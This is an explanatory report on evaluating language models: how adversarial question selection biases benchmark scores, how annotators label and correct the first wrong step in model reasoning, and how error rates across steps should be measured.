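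Selection also affects models related to the one the expert used. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered language tests against one model at a time and ranked a group of models on what remained. Models that shared a base with the filtering model never rose in the ranking. On the hardest versions of two tests, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could change their order.

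For *FrontierScience* (2026), Wang, Lin and colleagues at OpenAI had scientists and olympiad medallists write questions and try them on the company's internal models. The writers had to change an olympiad-style question if a model answered it correctly, and they discarded or heavily revised research questions on which a model scored well. The researchers expect this to bias the test against those models. GPT-5.2 nevertheless came first on the olympiad-style questions with 77%, one point ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. If the selection lowered GPT-5.2's score, its real lead could be larger by an unknown amount.

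Chance affects the score too, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose it fails a prompt one time in five. If the expert keeps that prompt after a single failure, the model has an 80% chance of passing it on a retest.

Most collections mix prompts that the model always fails with prompts that it fails only sometimes. Say an expert tries 1,000 prompts once each and keeps the ones the model fails. If the model always fails 100 of the prompts and fails each of the other 900 one time in five, the expert keeps all of the 100 and about 180 of the 900, or 280 in total. On a retest, the model fails the same 100 and about 36 of the 180, so it passes 51% of the set. A developer who updated the model between the two tests might credit the update with raising the score from 0% to 51%, even if the update changed nothing. If the expert kept only prompts that the model failed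 three times out of three, about 107 would remain, and the model would always fail 100 of them.

*EarthRecord* (2026), a test of questions about satellite images, shows that models differ in how consistently they fail the same questions. It put 226 questions to each model three times. Claude Opus 5.5 failed an average of about 25 questions per run, including 20 that it failed every time. GPT-6 Luna failed about 135 per run, but only 84 every time. If an expert kept Luna's failures from one run, more than a third would be questions that it got right in at least one other run.

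Adversarial selection also picks up questions with wrong reference answers, because a model's correct answer to one of them is marked as a failure. If 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong reference answers and a model fails 10% of the other 980, selection keeps the 98 real failures and probably all 20 faulty questions. The share of faulty questions then rises from 2% in the original set to 17% in the selected set.

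Rejecting questions that models get right tends to leave in questions that have no right answer, and Humanity's Last Exam may have this problem. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the organisers tested every question on leading models and rejected it if an AI could answer it. Yeadon and colleagues found faulty reference answers to its physics questions, and they also dropped 11 questions during labelling. Three of these described imaginary universes whose rules were too loose to determine a unique answer. Some of these faults could instead be mistakes that reviewers missed because the questions were very difficult.

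### HealthBench Professional

Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe how OpenAI reduced 15,079 conversations by physicians in 50 countries to 525 cases. The conversations cover consultations about patients, documentation and medical research. In some, physicians made good-faith requests, and in others they tried to make the model fail. Cruz and Rey-Blanco call the design "deliberately adversarial", although the good-faith cases make it less adversarial than a set made up only of attacks.

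Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each case, with positive points for what a response should contain and negative points for what it should avoid. The score for a case is the response's net points divided by the total positive points available. If a rubric has 20 positive points and a response earns 15 but loses 8 for a dangerous suggestion, it scores 7 out of 20, or 35%. The test's final score is the average over the 525 cases, adjusted for length because longer responses can otherwise score higher.

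In OpenAI's results, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1%, ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0%, and responses written by physicians scored 43.7%. These scores are based on rubrics and aren't the share of medical questions answered correctly. A response can omit half of what the rubric rewards and still be safe, and the cases aren't a random sample of what physicians ask. The physicians' low score also suggests that the rubrics require more than a busy doctor would normally write.

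The way a test is run can partly explain a low score. In 115 of the 525 cases, the physician sends a follow-up message. For example, one physician asks what the FODMAP diet is, then asks for a table of permitted foods. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found that a standard testing program passed on only the last message, so the model had to produce a table without knowing which diet it was for. When they supplied the whole conversation, their system's score rose from 52.2% to 58.5% under one automated grader. Nearly all of the gain came from the 115 cases with a follow-up, whose scores rose by about 29 points on average.

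Both researchers work for TietAI, which makes the system, so they benefit from the higher score. Still, their explanation is convincing, since nobody could answer "give me a table" properly without the first question. A developer who used the standard program might have concluded that the model was bad at medicine when in fact it had never received the request.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google used adversarial selection on questions that need no expert. They began with social media posts that showed models making elementary mistakes, identified 23 skills involved and wrote new questions for them. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

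To build Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind tried each question four times on five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and kept it only if any model got it wrong at least once. The question also had to be easy to explain and solvable without special knowledge, and a failure had to seem absurd in such a capable model. A total of 321 questions passed. The finished exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

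This rule is much looser than the one for Humanity's Last Exam. Five models each try a question four times, which gives 20 chances for an error. If every model answered correctly 99% of the time, the question would still have an 18% chance of producing at least one error. At 95% accuracy, the chance rises to 64%. The rule can therefore keep many questions that models nearly always get right.

This helps explain why the five best of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly across repeated tries, they averaged 85.8%, with results ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal identifies the best model as GPT-6.2 Astra, which wasn't among the five used for selection.

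The fall from about 97% to 85.8% is smaller than random errors would have produced. Assuming four tries at each question, a model has to give 16 correct answers to pass a family. If it were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would pass only 61% of families. The actual figure is higher because the errors are concentrated in a minority of families, where the model fails repeatedly. Developers can study those families. Misreading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and Rojas reports that the most common mistakes were misjudging position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%).

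The 85.8% doesn't measure how reliable these models are on simple requests in general. The researchers kept the original questions because a model had failed them, and wrote the variations to resemble them. The models would probably do better on simple questions chosen at random.

### How to estimate an ordinary error rate

The most direct method is to have experts judge the answers to a random sample of real requests. OpenAI separates this from testing on difficult cases. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.5, OpenAI says it built one set of conversations around cases that its earlier models had handled poorly, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The documentation has another section for prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, and a third for OpenAI's tests on cases that users had flagged. Flagged cases are also a biased sample, because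 users can only report the errors they notice.

Reviewing random samples takes a lot of expert time. To estimate a 5% error rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs experts to review about 456 answers. At 20 minutes each, they would spend 152 hours and find only about 23 failures. A random sample may also miss rare but dangerous mistakes, so a developer still needs experts who look for them deliberately.

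If a developer can't use real requests, for example because patient records are private, professionals can write cases from their own practice. For *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, 145 nurses in three Kenyan counties produced 7,606 scenarios from front-line care. The nurses drew on their work rather than on a model's failures, so the set isn't biased against a particular model. But it isn't a random sample of patients, because nurses are more likely to write about memorable cases than routine ones.

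Experts who work by revising prompts could also keep their first drafts. In the tax example, the model passed rounds 1 and 2, and a record that begins at round 3 omits this. If the experts write 200 realistic first requests and the model fails 30, its error rate on those requests is 15%, regardless of how it does on the harder versions. Keeping the drafts takes almost no extra work, since the experts have already judged the answers, but the rate applies only to the kind of request that experts think of first.

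Running a prompt several times shows whether the model fails it consistently or only occasionally. An expert can require several failures before keeping a prompt, but then needs new runs to score the model, because the prompt was kept only if the earlier runs failed. The developer should report both how often the model passes and how many prompts it passes every time. A user who asks a question once cares about the first figure, while a company that runs the same task thousands of times also needs the second.

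Choosing prompts that at least one of several models failed makes comparisons between those models fairer. If the expert keeps every prompt that A or B failed in the 10,000-prompt example, the set has 975 prompts and both models score about 49%. But a third model, C, that also fails 5% of prompts independently would score 95%, because its failures weren't used to choose the prompts. New models can look better than old ones for the same reason. Google is asking the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, in a contest that runs until December 15, 2026, and winning entries may shape later versions of Humanity's First Exam. Questions chosen this way will be biased against the models people use now.

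## Finding the first error in an answer and correcting it

When an expert finds a prompt that a model answers incorrectly, the developer usually wants to know where the answer went wrong and what should have been there instead. Experts often disagree about which step is wrong, partly because projects define errors differently.

### The task and a worked example

*ProcessBench* defines the task for a problem *P* and a solution *S* = {*s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁}, whose *n* steps are numbered from zero. The reviewer returns the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right.

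One of its problems asks for the whole number *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, answered in five steps.

| Index | The model's step | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360°. | Yes |
| 1 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°. | Yes |
| 2 | cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°). | No |
| 3 | Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°. | Yes |
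| 4 | So *n* = 28. | No |

The first error is at index 2, because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. A calculator confirms this, giving about −0.88 for cos 208° and about +0.88 for cos(−28°). The step's remark that cosine is symmetric about 180° is true, but it means that cos θ = cos(360° − θ). The model's rule holds for sine. With the right formula, cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°) = cos 152°, so *n* = 152.

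The same error can be described as a misapplied formula or a misunderstood concept, and *ProcessBench* didn't ask its annotators to choose. It gave them four broad kinds of error to look for (faulty mathematics, faulty logic, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications) and encouraged them to rely on their own expertise for the rest. Yeadon and colleagues did ask for the type of error in the pilot for their physics study, but dropped the question after two of the categories accounted for about three quarters of the judgements.

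### What to do with the later steps

Step 3 of the cosine solution correctly simplifies an expression that should never have appeared, so reviewers could disagree about whether to mark it right. *ProcessBench* avoids this dispute by labelling no steps after the first error, and *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) deletes those steps from its data.

Other projects label every step and need a rule for these cases. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded proofs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 under the strict standard of a mathematics competition, which counts any step derived from a mistake as a mistake. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), a study of logic puzzles, judged the premise and the conclusion of each step separately. Under its scheme, step 2 of the cosine solution is a "deductive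 failure", a false conclusion drawn from a true premise. Step 4 is a "compounded failure", since both its premise and its conclusion are false. The scheme uses "fortuitous correctness" for a false premise that happens to produce a true conclusion.

The number of errors depends on the rule used to count them. The model made only one mistake in the cosine solution, but the solution has three wrong steps under the competition rule and two if each statement is judged on its own. Pandit and colleagues' experts marked 780 of 1,860 steps (42%) wrong. The models may have made fewer than 780 separate mistakes, because a ten-step proof that goes wrong at its third step and builds on that error can add eight wrong steps to the count.

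When annotators record only the first error, they may not record the one that made the final answer wrong. In an example that Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators, an object falls from a height *R*, but step 2 of the solution uses 2*R*. Step 7 contains a separate mistake about relative displacement, and this mistake determines the final number. The correct label is still step 2. The researchers preferred this rule because deciding which step was most to blame would require a further, less reliable judgement. A developer who assumes that the labelled errors caused the wrong answers will sometimes work on the wrong weakness.

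### Where one step ends and the next begins

The label is a position, so it depends on how the text was divided. If Qwen had put its first two steps in one paragraph, the same mistake would have had index 1.

Models usually separate steps with blank lines, but inconsistently. Some of the solutions collected for *ProcessBench* contained many fragments too short to judge, and others packed several inferences into one long paragraph. The researchers removed all the line breaks and had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, insert new ones. It altered the wording of fewer than 0.5% of the solutions, and the researchers threw out any whose final answer had changed. Yeadon and colleagues dealt with the problem earlier, by instructing the models to number their steps and perform one logical operation in each.

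Dividing a solution into smaller steps locates an error more precisely but gives reviewers more chances to disagree. For example, if one step of a solution reads "by symmetry, subtract the angle from 180°" and the next reads "so cos 208° = cos(−28°)", one reviewer might blame the plan and another the equation. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot, six annotators labelled the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error but only 43% of the time on the exact step. When a difference of one step counted as agreement, agreement on the step rose to 64%. Allowing this difference is fairer when neighbouring steps are both defensible, but it also produces more matches by chance.

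Clear boundaries seem to help models as well. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the first error in their own wrong solutions. Models chose a point at or before the first error in 60–80% of cases when they had written the solution one step at a time, and in 30–45% when they had written it as ordinary continuous text. Three other models jointly determined which step counted as the first error, but all three picked the same step only about half the time, so the comparison between the two formats is more trustworthy than either percentage.

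### How *ProcessBench* arrived at its labels

*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four existing tests: GSM8K (grade-school problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (both olympiad problems). Twelve open Qwen and Llama models, all from 2024, wrote the solutions. The researchers selected equal numbers with right and wrong final answers.

The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. Many of the problems were hard even for them. They only had to find the faulty step in someone else's solution, but they became slow and hesitant whenever they were unsure how to solve the problem. The researchers therefore gave them the reference solutions and told them to keep checking every step.

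Three annotators labelled each solution. If they didn't all give the same index, a fourth joined them, and then a fifth if needed, until three labels matched. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because five annotators couldn't produce three matching labels. They also dropped the solutions, under 1%, in which the final answer was wrong but the annotators had found no wrong step.

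| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three annotators agreed, solutions with an error | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| First three annotators agreed, solutions without an error | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |
| Solutions with a right final answer that contained an error | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

Agreement is lower on the solutions with an error because the annotators have to name the same step, not just agree that something is wrong. On the hardest set, Omni-MATH, more than half of these solutions needed a fourth or fifth annotator. 26.6% needed all five, which means that two of the five experts disagreed with the label given as correct in the data set.

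Even these figures overstate how often annotators agree, because they leave out the discarded solutions. Suppose that each annotator independently picks the right step 75% of the time and that wrong choices never coincide. The first three would then agree on 47% of the solutions that survive, almost exactly the figure for Omni-MATH. But the rule would discard only about 10% of solutions, and the researchers discarded about 30% across all four sets, including the easy ones. The most likely explanation is that annotators agreed readily on many solutions and hardly at all on others, and the rule removed mostly the second group. The remaining solutions therefore make the location of errors look more certain than it would in a typical batch of flawed solutions, and they probably contain fewer of the subtle errors for which a developer most needs an expert.

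The reference solutions may also have influenced the labels. They make it easier to see that a final answer is wrong and to work backwards from it. They are less helpful when the final answer is right, and can even make the reader less careful. Yeadon and colleagues, who also labelled solutions with the correct answer in view, acknowledge that this may have caused them to miss subtle errors in solutions with correct final answers.

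### Right answers with wrong steps

*ProcessBench*'s best-known finding, shown in the last row of the table, is that 259 of the 500 Omni-MATH solutions that reached the right answer contained a wrong step. This share rose with problem difficulty for every model. If a developer rewarded a model whenever its final answer matched the key, about half of the rewarded solutions to problems like these would be faulty.

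That figure shouldn't be applied to current models. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made process errors in 24 of the 154 solutions that had right answers (16%). The difference between the two figures isn't a clean measure of progress, because the studies cover different subjects and *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error, while Yeadon and colleagues don't.

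They also classified the 24 errors by their effect, and most were harmless to the result. Eight occurred in a line of reasoning that the model abandoned or later repaired, seven were false side remarks, and seven were slips in arithmetic or algebra too small to change the answer. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their conclusion. One of these was for a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a particular resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the frequency moves down, but it gave a decrease in amplitude as the reason, when the actual reason is the added mass.

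The share of right answers with a process error is a poor measure of how many were right by luck. For training, even a harmless false statement may be worth removing, since the same error could matter in another problem. A reader who only wants to know whether to rely on the conclusion would care mainly about the two.

### Recording a correction

In *MR-Ben*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to identify the first wrong step, explain why it is wrong and provide a correction. An annotator might record the following for the cosine solution:

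| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| First wrong step | 2 |
| Reason | cos(180° − θ) is −cos θ, so the sign is wrong |
| Correction | cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°) = cos 152° |

The collection has 5,975 solutions written by three models available in February 2024, covering seven subjects, including medicine, logic and computer programming. A computer flagged every solution with a wrong final answer, and annotators read the solutions with right answers in full to see whether the reasoning supported the answer. Two annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed about whether it was correct or where it first went wrong, a quality controller decided. Other annotators then checked that the labels for different solutions to the same problem were consistent, and a small senior group inspected a 10% sample. The annotators needed only a bachelor's degree, less than *ProcessBench* required, but they also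 had to do well on a trial set in their subject.

Zeng and colleagues also define the wrong step differently, as the first step after which the reasoning can no longer reach the correct result. A false side remark doesn't fit that definition, so their annotators should pass over it, while Yeadon and colleagues' annotators should stop there. For programming, Zeng and colleagues treat each line of code as a step. The average program has 32.5 lines, compared with five to seven steps for a solution in the other subjects, so identifying the exact step is much harder in programming.

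An expert can correct an error by changing as little as possible or by starting again. One minimal repair to the cosine solution replaces 180° with 360° in the formula. Another inserts the missing minus sign, so that cos 208° = −cos(−28°). Step 3 then becomes −cos 28°, and one more line converts that to cos 152°. Both repairs are correct, so anyone who compares a model's repair with an expert's has to accept different wording and sometimes different mathematics.

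Changing only the last line, from 28 to 152, is the worst option because it leaves a false step above the right answer, and a model trained on the result learns that step too.

Some errors can't be fixed with a small edit. In one of the proofs that Pandit and colleagues studied, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about a polynomial but proved it for only one value. Changing a number or a sign would not fix that, so the expert has to supply a new argument. At other times, experts rewrite an answer only because they would have solved the problem another way. The new version may be better to read, but it no longer shows which part of the model's attempt was wrong.

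A useful compromise is to rewrite one step and leave the rest. In *MAGIC*, by Wu, Seoh and colleagues, four computer science students checked models' reasoning about photographs, judging 8,403 steps and writing 2,700 corrections. Each correction had to be a full replacement that fitted between the steps before and after it, not just a comment on what was wrong. This gives developers a wrong and a right version of the same step in the same context, which they can use in step-level training. For example, the method in *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) first teaches a model to prefer correct intermediate steps, then teaches it to correct itself.

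### Letting the model continue from the repair

A replacement step also lets the developer test the effect of the error. The developer keeps everything before the error, inserts the corrected step, deletes the rest and lets the model finish. In the cosine problem, the model would receive steps 0 and 1 followed by "cos 208° = cos 152°", and it would only have to read off 152. If the model reaches the right answer, the error at step 2 was enough to make the original answer wrong. If it doesn't, either the correction was inadequate or the model made another mistake later.

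A single success after a correction proves little, because a model can give a different answer each time. The developer needs to run several continuations and compare them with attempts made without the correction. For example, in 20 attempts from each starting point, a model might succeed 5 times with the wrong step left in, 12 times continuing from the steps before it, and 18 times continuing from the corrected step. Removing the error would then account for 7 of the 13 extra successes, and the expert's correction for the other 6. If the developer hadn't tested removing the error on its own, they would attribute all 13 to the correction.

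An uncorrected error doesn't always ruin the answer. Wu and colleagues had five models continue from reasoning that contained a mistake, then used an automated judge to determine how often the continuation included the point made in the human correction. The rates ranged from 26% for a model with seven billion parameters to 47% for one with 72 billion.

In Samanta and colleagues' experiments, models that restarted from a point before the first error reached the right answer two to four times as often as models that restarted with the error still in place. The size of this effect is uncertain because the models chose their own restarting points, and they may have located the error more easily in problems they were better able to solve. Restarting earlier also leaves more of the solution to redo, which gives the model more room to try another approach.

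When the error comes near the end, as in the cosine example, the corrected step is almost the answer, and success shows only that the model can copy it. The test is more informative when several difficult steps remain after it.

It also assumes that the model's written reasoning determines its answer, which is not always true. Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, studied two small models that reason in writing before they translate a sentence. In its reasoning about how to translate a chick's down into Spanish, one model chose *plumilla*, a pen nib, instead of *plumón*, and the mistake carried over into the translation. In a sample of translations into Urdu, bilingual specialists confirmed 179 reasoning errors, some of them borderline, but the error appeared in the final text in only 41% of their judgements. For Spanish the figure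 was 84%, based on just 31 errors.

Bao and Carpuat then altered the reasoning and had the model translate again. Small corrections made little difference to translation quality. Stronger interventions removed more of the errors but only sometimes improved quality. If an expert repairs a step and the answer stays the same, the repair may still be sound, because the answer may not have depended on that step.

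### Whether models need to know where the error is

Experts are expensive, so it matters how much of their work a model could do once told that its answer is wrong. A reviewer can give the model increasing help by saying only that the answer is wrong, by also pointing out the first error, or by supplying the corrected step.

Telling a model only whether its first answer was right or wrong has modest effects. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested this on five models and found that it raised accuracy by between 1.1 points, for DeepSeek-R1, and 7.4 points, for GPT-4o, compared with simply asking them to reconsider. Much of the gain came from models keeping correct answers, which they sometimes abandoned when asked to reconsider but almost never abandoned after learning that they were correct. The stronger models also corrected some wrong answers, while the weaker ones corrected few.

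Zeng and colleagues gave models a task closer to a reviewer's, which was to find the first error in solutions that were all wrong. They sometimes told the models that the solutions were wrong. Llama 3 70B found the first error in 14.5% of the solutions without being told and in 34.6% when told. GPT-4 Turbo hardly changed, from 40.9% to 41.6%. It seems that Llama, the weaker model, often missed the error because it judged the solution correct, while GPT-4 Turbo recognized that the solution was wrong but couldn't locate the error.

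Samanta and colleagues report much larger gains. When an outside check showed that an answer was wrong, their models looked for the first error, returned to the step before it and tried again. They ended up 20–40% more accurate than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But the check also let them keep trying until they were right. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in four, even if its failures don't improve later attempts. The researchers say they can't distinguish genuine correction from well-organised retrying. When the models checked their own answers instead, a single check did more harm than good, spoiling 10.9% of the correct answers and fixing 6.2% of the wrong ones.

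Tyen and colleagues (2024) found that models could correct an error once somebody had shown them where it was but were poor at finding it themselves. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) relies on this result without retesting it, and supplies the wrong claim in its own experiments. Samanta and colleagues find the result unsurprising, since a model that restarts from a correct beginning needs only the ability to solve the problem.

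If the finding still holds, an expert helps most by locating the error, and writing out the correction adds less. But the evidence is two years old, and the larger models in Samanta and colleagues' study located their own errors more accurately than the smaller ones, so the strongest models of late 2026 may need less help.

Experts can still find errors in strong models' work. The mathematicians in the study by Pandit and colleagues judged only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 proofs free of error. Checking 200 proofs took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours each, and the experts had the official solutions in front of them. Nobody measured whether their corrections would lead to better final answers than the model could produce by itself. The physicians' low scores on HealthBench Professional don't settle this either, because those physicians wrote their own responses instead of editing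 a model's.

The comparison should include a cheap alternative as well as an expert. A developer could give a current model the same set of wrong answers with each of the three levels of help, and have other experts judge the results without knowing which level the model received. If the verdict alone worked as well as a corrected step, it would be hard to justify paying a specialist to write corrections for measurement, though they could still be worthwhile as training material.

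### Omissions

The definition of the first error fits false statements well but omissions less well, because a missing statement has no position in the answer.

Projects disagree about whether an omission is an error. Pandit and colleagues' experts gave no credit for an inference unless the proof justified it. Yeadon and colleagues mark an error only when the solution asserts something false, so they let an unsupported but plausible claim pass. A proof that skips a difficult but true lemma would fail under the first rule and pass under the second. The difference suits the material, because a gap defeats a proof's purpose of justifying its conclusion, while physicists commonly leave out routine algebra.

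When an omission counts as an error, the label naturally belongs on the step that depends on what is missing. One of Claude Sonnet 4's proofs divided a problem into cases but left out the one in which a certain number is even and a remainder lies between 0 and ⅓. The experts marked the case analysis as incomplete, which was reasonable because the proof presented a partial list of cases there as a full one.

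Flawed advice often contains no incorrect step. A reply about chest pain might describe several possible causes accurately but never tell the reader to seek emergency care. Every sentence is true, and the omission causes no error later in the reply. A reviewer who follows the formal definition has to return −1, the label for an answer without errors, even though someone who relies on the reply could die. A rubric with a criterion for urgent referral would catch the omission, so reviewers need a rubric as well as step labels when an answer can fail by leaving something out.

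### False premises in the prompt

The indices start at the first step of the answer, so a reviewer can't use them to mark a mistake in the question. If the cosine prompt had read, "Using the fact that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), find *n*," the model could have reached 28 by reasoning validly from that false identity. Under Yeadon and colleagues' rule, the first step that repeats the identity would be the first error, because it asserts something false about mathematics. A reviewer who takes the prompt as given would return −1.

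It helps to separate the instructions in a prompt from its claims. The depreciation prompt included an instruction to assume a 25% tax rate, and an assumption like that can't be false, even if no company pays that rate. The cosine prompt included a claim about how a function behaves. A good answer follows the instruction and challenges the claim. Reviewers also need somewhere to record that the error was in the prompt, or the developer will blame the model for the user's mistake.

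Test designers mostly avoid the difficulty by removing faulty questions, as Yeadon and colleagues did with several physics questions. This makes labels easier to agree on, but the resulting tests provide little evidence of how models handle users who are wrong.

Models also add premises that aren't in the question. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues took 25 well-known puzzles and wrote 149 variations with different answers. Models often gave the solution to the famous version, and in some cases their reasoning cited conditions that the new version didn't contain. The definition of the first error is easy to apply here, because it is the first step that misstates the puzzle. But reviewers may also know the famous version and mistakenly read it into the question.

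### Reasoning that corrects itself

Newer models often write long reasoning in which they try an idea, notice that it fails and go back. Suppose that Qwen had added two steps to its cosine solution:

| Index | Added step |
|---|---|
| 5 | Check: cos 208° is negative and cos 28° is positive, so the rule in step 2 was wrong. |
| 6 | Instead, cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°) = cos 152°, so *n* = 152. |

The final answer is now right, and the model found its own mistake. Where is the first error? The answer depends on the project.

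| Rule | Label for the extended solution |
|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues: earliest false statement, even if the model repairs it | 2 |
| Zeng and colleagues: earliest step that puts the right result out of reach | None |
| Bao and Carpuat: separate label for errors that the model fixes | Step 2, "fixed later", and left out of the analysis |

The label "none" suits someone who will use only the answer, because nothing false remains in the conclusion. A developer who wants to stop the model from confusing sine with cosine needs the label "2". Giving repaired errors their own label, as Bao and Carpuat's scheme allows, meets both needs.

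Yeadon and colleagues found that exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement in their pilot. They decided to count false statements as errors, but not attempts that the model tries and abandons. For example, a model can apply conservation of energy, see that it doesn't solve the problem and drop it without making an error, as long as it applied the law correctly. The rule is clear, but annotators have to check the mathematics in every abandoned attempt, and these attempts may make up most of the text.

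When a model corrects itself, the steps after its first error can also be valuable, contrary to the usual assumption. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, point out that right and wrong steps often alternate in long reasoning. Their labels mark the steps where an error propagates and the point where it ceases. In the extended cosine solution, the error propagates to step 4 and ceases when the model corrects itself. A model trained on labels that stop at step 2 would learn nothing about the value of the check in step 5, arguably the best step in the solution.

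A common way to label steps without people is to let a model continue from a step many times and treat the step as sound if the continuations usually reach the right answer. This method is biased because a model that is good at noticing its mistakes can reach the right answer from a wrong step, which makes the step look sound. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) tries to correct this bias. The labels become less reliable as models get better at correcting themselves, a problem that doesn't arise when a person reads the step.

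For agents, models that carry out a series of actions with software tools, a single index records even less of what happened. *When to Intervene?* (2026) replaces it with three points: where the error begins, where the agent recognises it and where the agent has recovered. For the extended cosine solution, these would be steps 2, 5 and 6. Models draft the annotations, and people check each one against the agent's record. Each annotation also states what counts as recovery, for example that a deleted file is back in place. Failed attempts to fix an error count as part of that error, but a problem that returns after a confirmed recovery counts as a new one. An agent can also recover without recognising the error, for example by overwriting a damaged file without noticing the damage.

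## Where errors appear in answers, conversations and agent runs

Studies in which reviewers mark the first error in each answer usually find that it comes early. In *ProcessBench*, a large share of first errors fell at steps 0 to 3 in GSM8K and MATH and at steps 1 to 5 in the two olympiad sets. Zeng and colleagues covered seven subjects, and in most of them the first error came on average at about the third of five steps.

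These figures don't show that models are weakest at the start of a solution. The third of five steps is the middle, and the "early" range covers more than half of the average flawed solution. In GSM8K, flawed solutions averaged only 5.3 steps, so steps 0 to 3 make up about three quarters of a typical one. In the other three sets, the "early" range covers between 56% and 59%.

### Counting first errors and measuring risk

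The counts can also fall from step to step even when the risk doesn't. Suppose 100 answers have five steps each, and every step has a 20% chance of being wrong if all the steps before it are right.

| Step | Answers still correct on reaching it | First errors | Risk at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| 3 | 64 | 13 | 20% |
| 4 | 51 | 10 | 20% |
| 5 | 41 | 8 | 20% |

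The last step has fewer than half as many first errors as the first step, only because fewer answers are still error-free when they reach it. About 33 answers finish without any error.

The proper measure of risk at step *k* is

*h*(*k*) = *d*(*k*) / *n*(*k*)

where *d*(*k*) is the number of first errors at step *k* and *n*(*k*) is the number of answers that reach step *k* without an earlier error. Statisticians call this the hazard and use it in medicine, for example to calculate what share of the patients alive at the start of a year die during it.

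*n*(*k*) excludes answers that end before step *k*. Only 34% of the flawed OlympiadBench solutions in *ProcessBench* have ten or more steps, so the rest can't have their first error at step ten. Answers with no errors count in *n*(*k*) up to their last step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same rule to the first time an agent makes a claim that ends its episode. An agent that has made no claim by step 20 stays in the denominator until then.

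Even the hazard can be misleading when it is calculated across both easy and hard problems. Suppose half the problems in a set carry a 5% risk at every step and the other half carry a 40% risk. The overall risk is 22.5% at step 1. By step 5, most of the answers to hard problems have already failed, so the overall risk falls to about 10%, even though the risk per step has not changed for either kind of problem.

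Runs by the same model can vary widely in how long they last before failing. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested models on tasks of up to 400 steps. Five of 20 runs by a 32-billion-parameter model failed within 25 steps, and six never failed.

### Evidence on early and late steps

In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 14 models most often made their first error in mathematical reasoning at steps 3 to 5. The paper treats this as evidence that early mistakes are the main cause of failure, and its scoring rule penalises them most. But the risk of a first error must have risen after step 1, because a constant risk would produce the most first errors at step 1, before any answers have gone wrong. The risk probably starts low because models often begin by restating the problem or a familiar rule, as Qwen did in the cosine solution, and seldom get that wrong.

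Later steps may seem more error-prone for reasons other than their position. *VisualPRM* (2025) reports that, in a set of solutions to problems with images, the error rate was lower in the first three steps and then rose. It attributes the rise to harder problems needing more steps, so a larger share of the later steps come from hard problems. The rate also includes errors that follow from earlier mistakes. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), models made an error in 3.1% of the steps that followed a correct one and in 8.9% of those that followed a wrong one. Some of that difference may also come from hard problems, where both steps are more likely to be wrong.

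One way to remove the effect of earlier mistakes is to give the model the correct answers to all previous steps. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Omanic* with 967 questions, each combining four smaller ones. One question takes the number of three-member committees that seven candidates can form, and asks which political party was founded that many years before 1968 in the country of the playwright who wrote *Candida*. The model has to identify Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, then calculate 35, and then choose Fine Gael from four options.

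| Model and method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 86% | 87% | 85% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning in writing | 94% | 96% | 93% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, answering directly | 91% | 88% | 87% | 68% |
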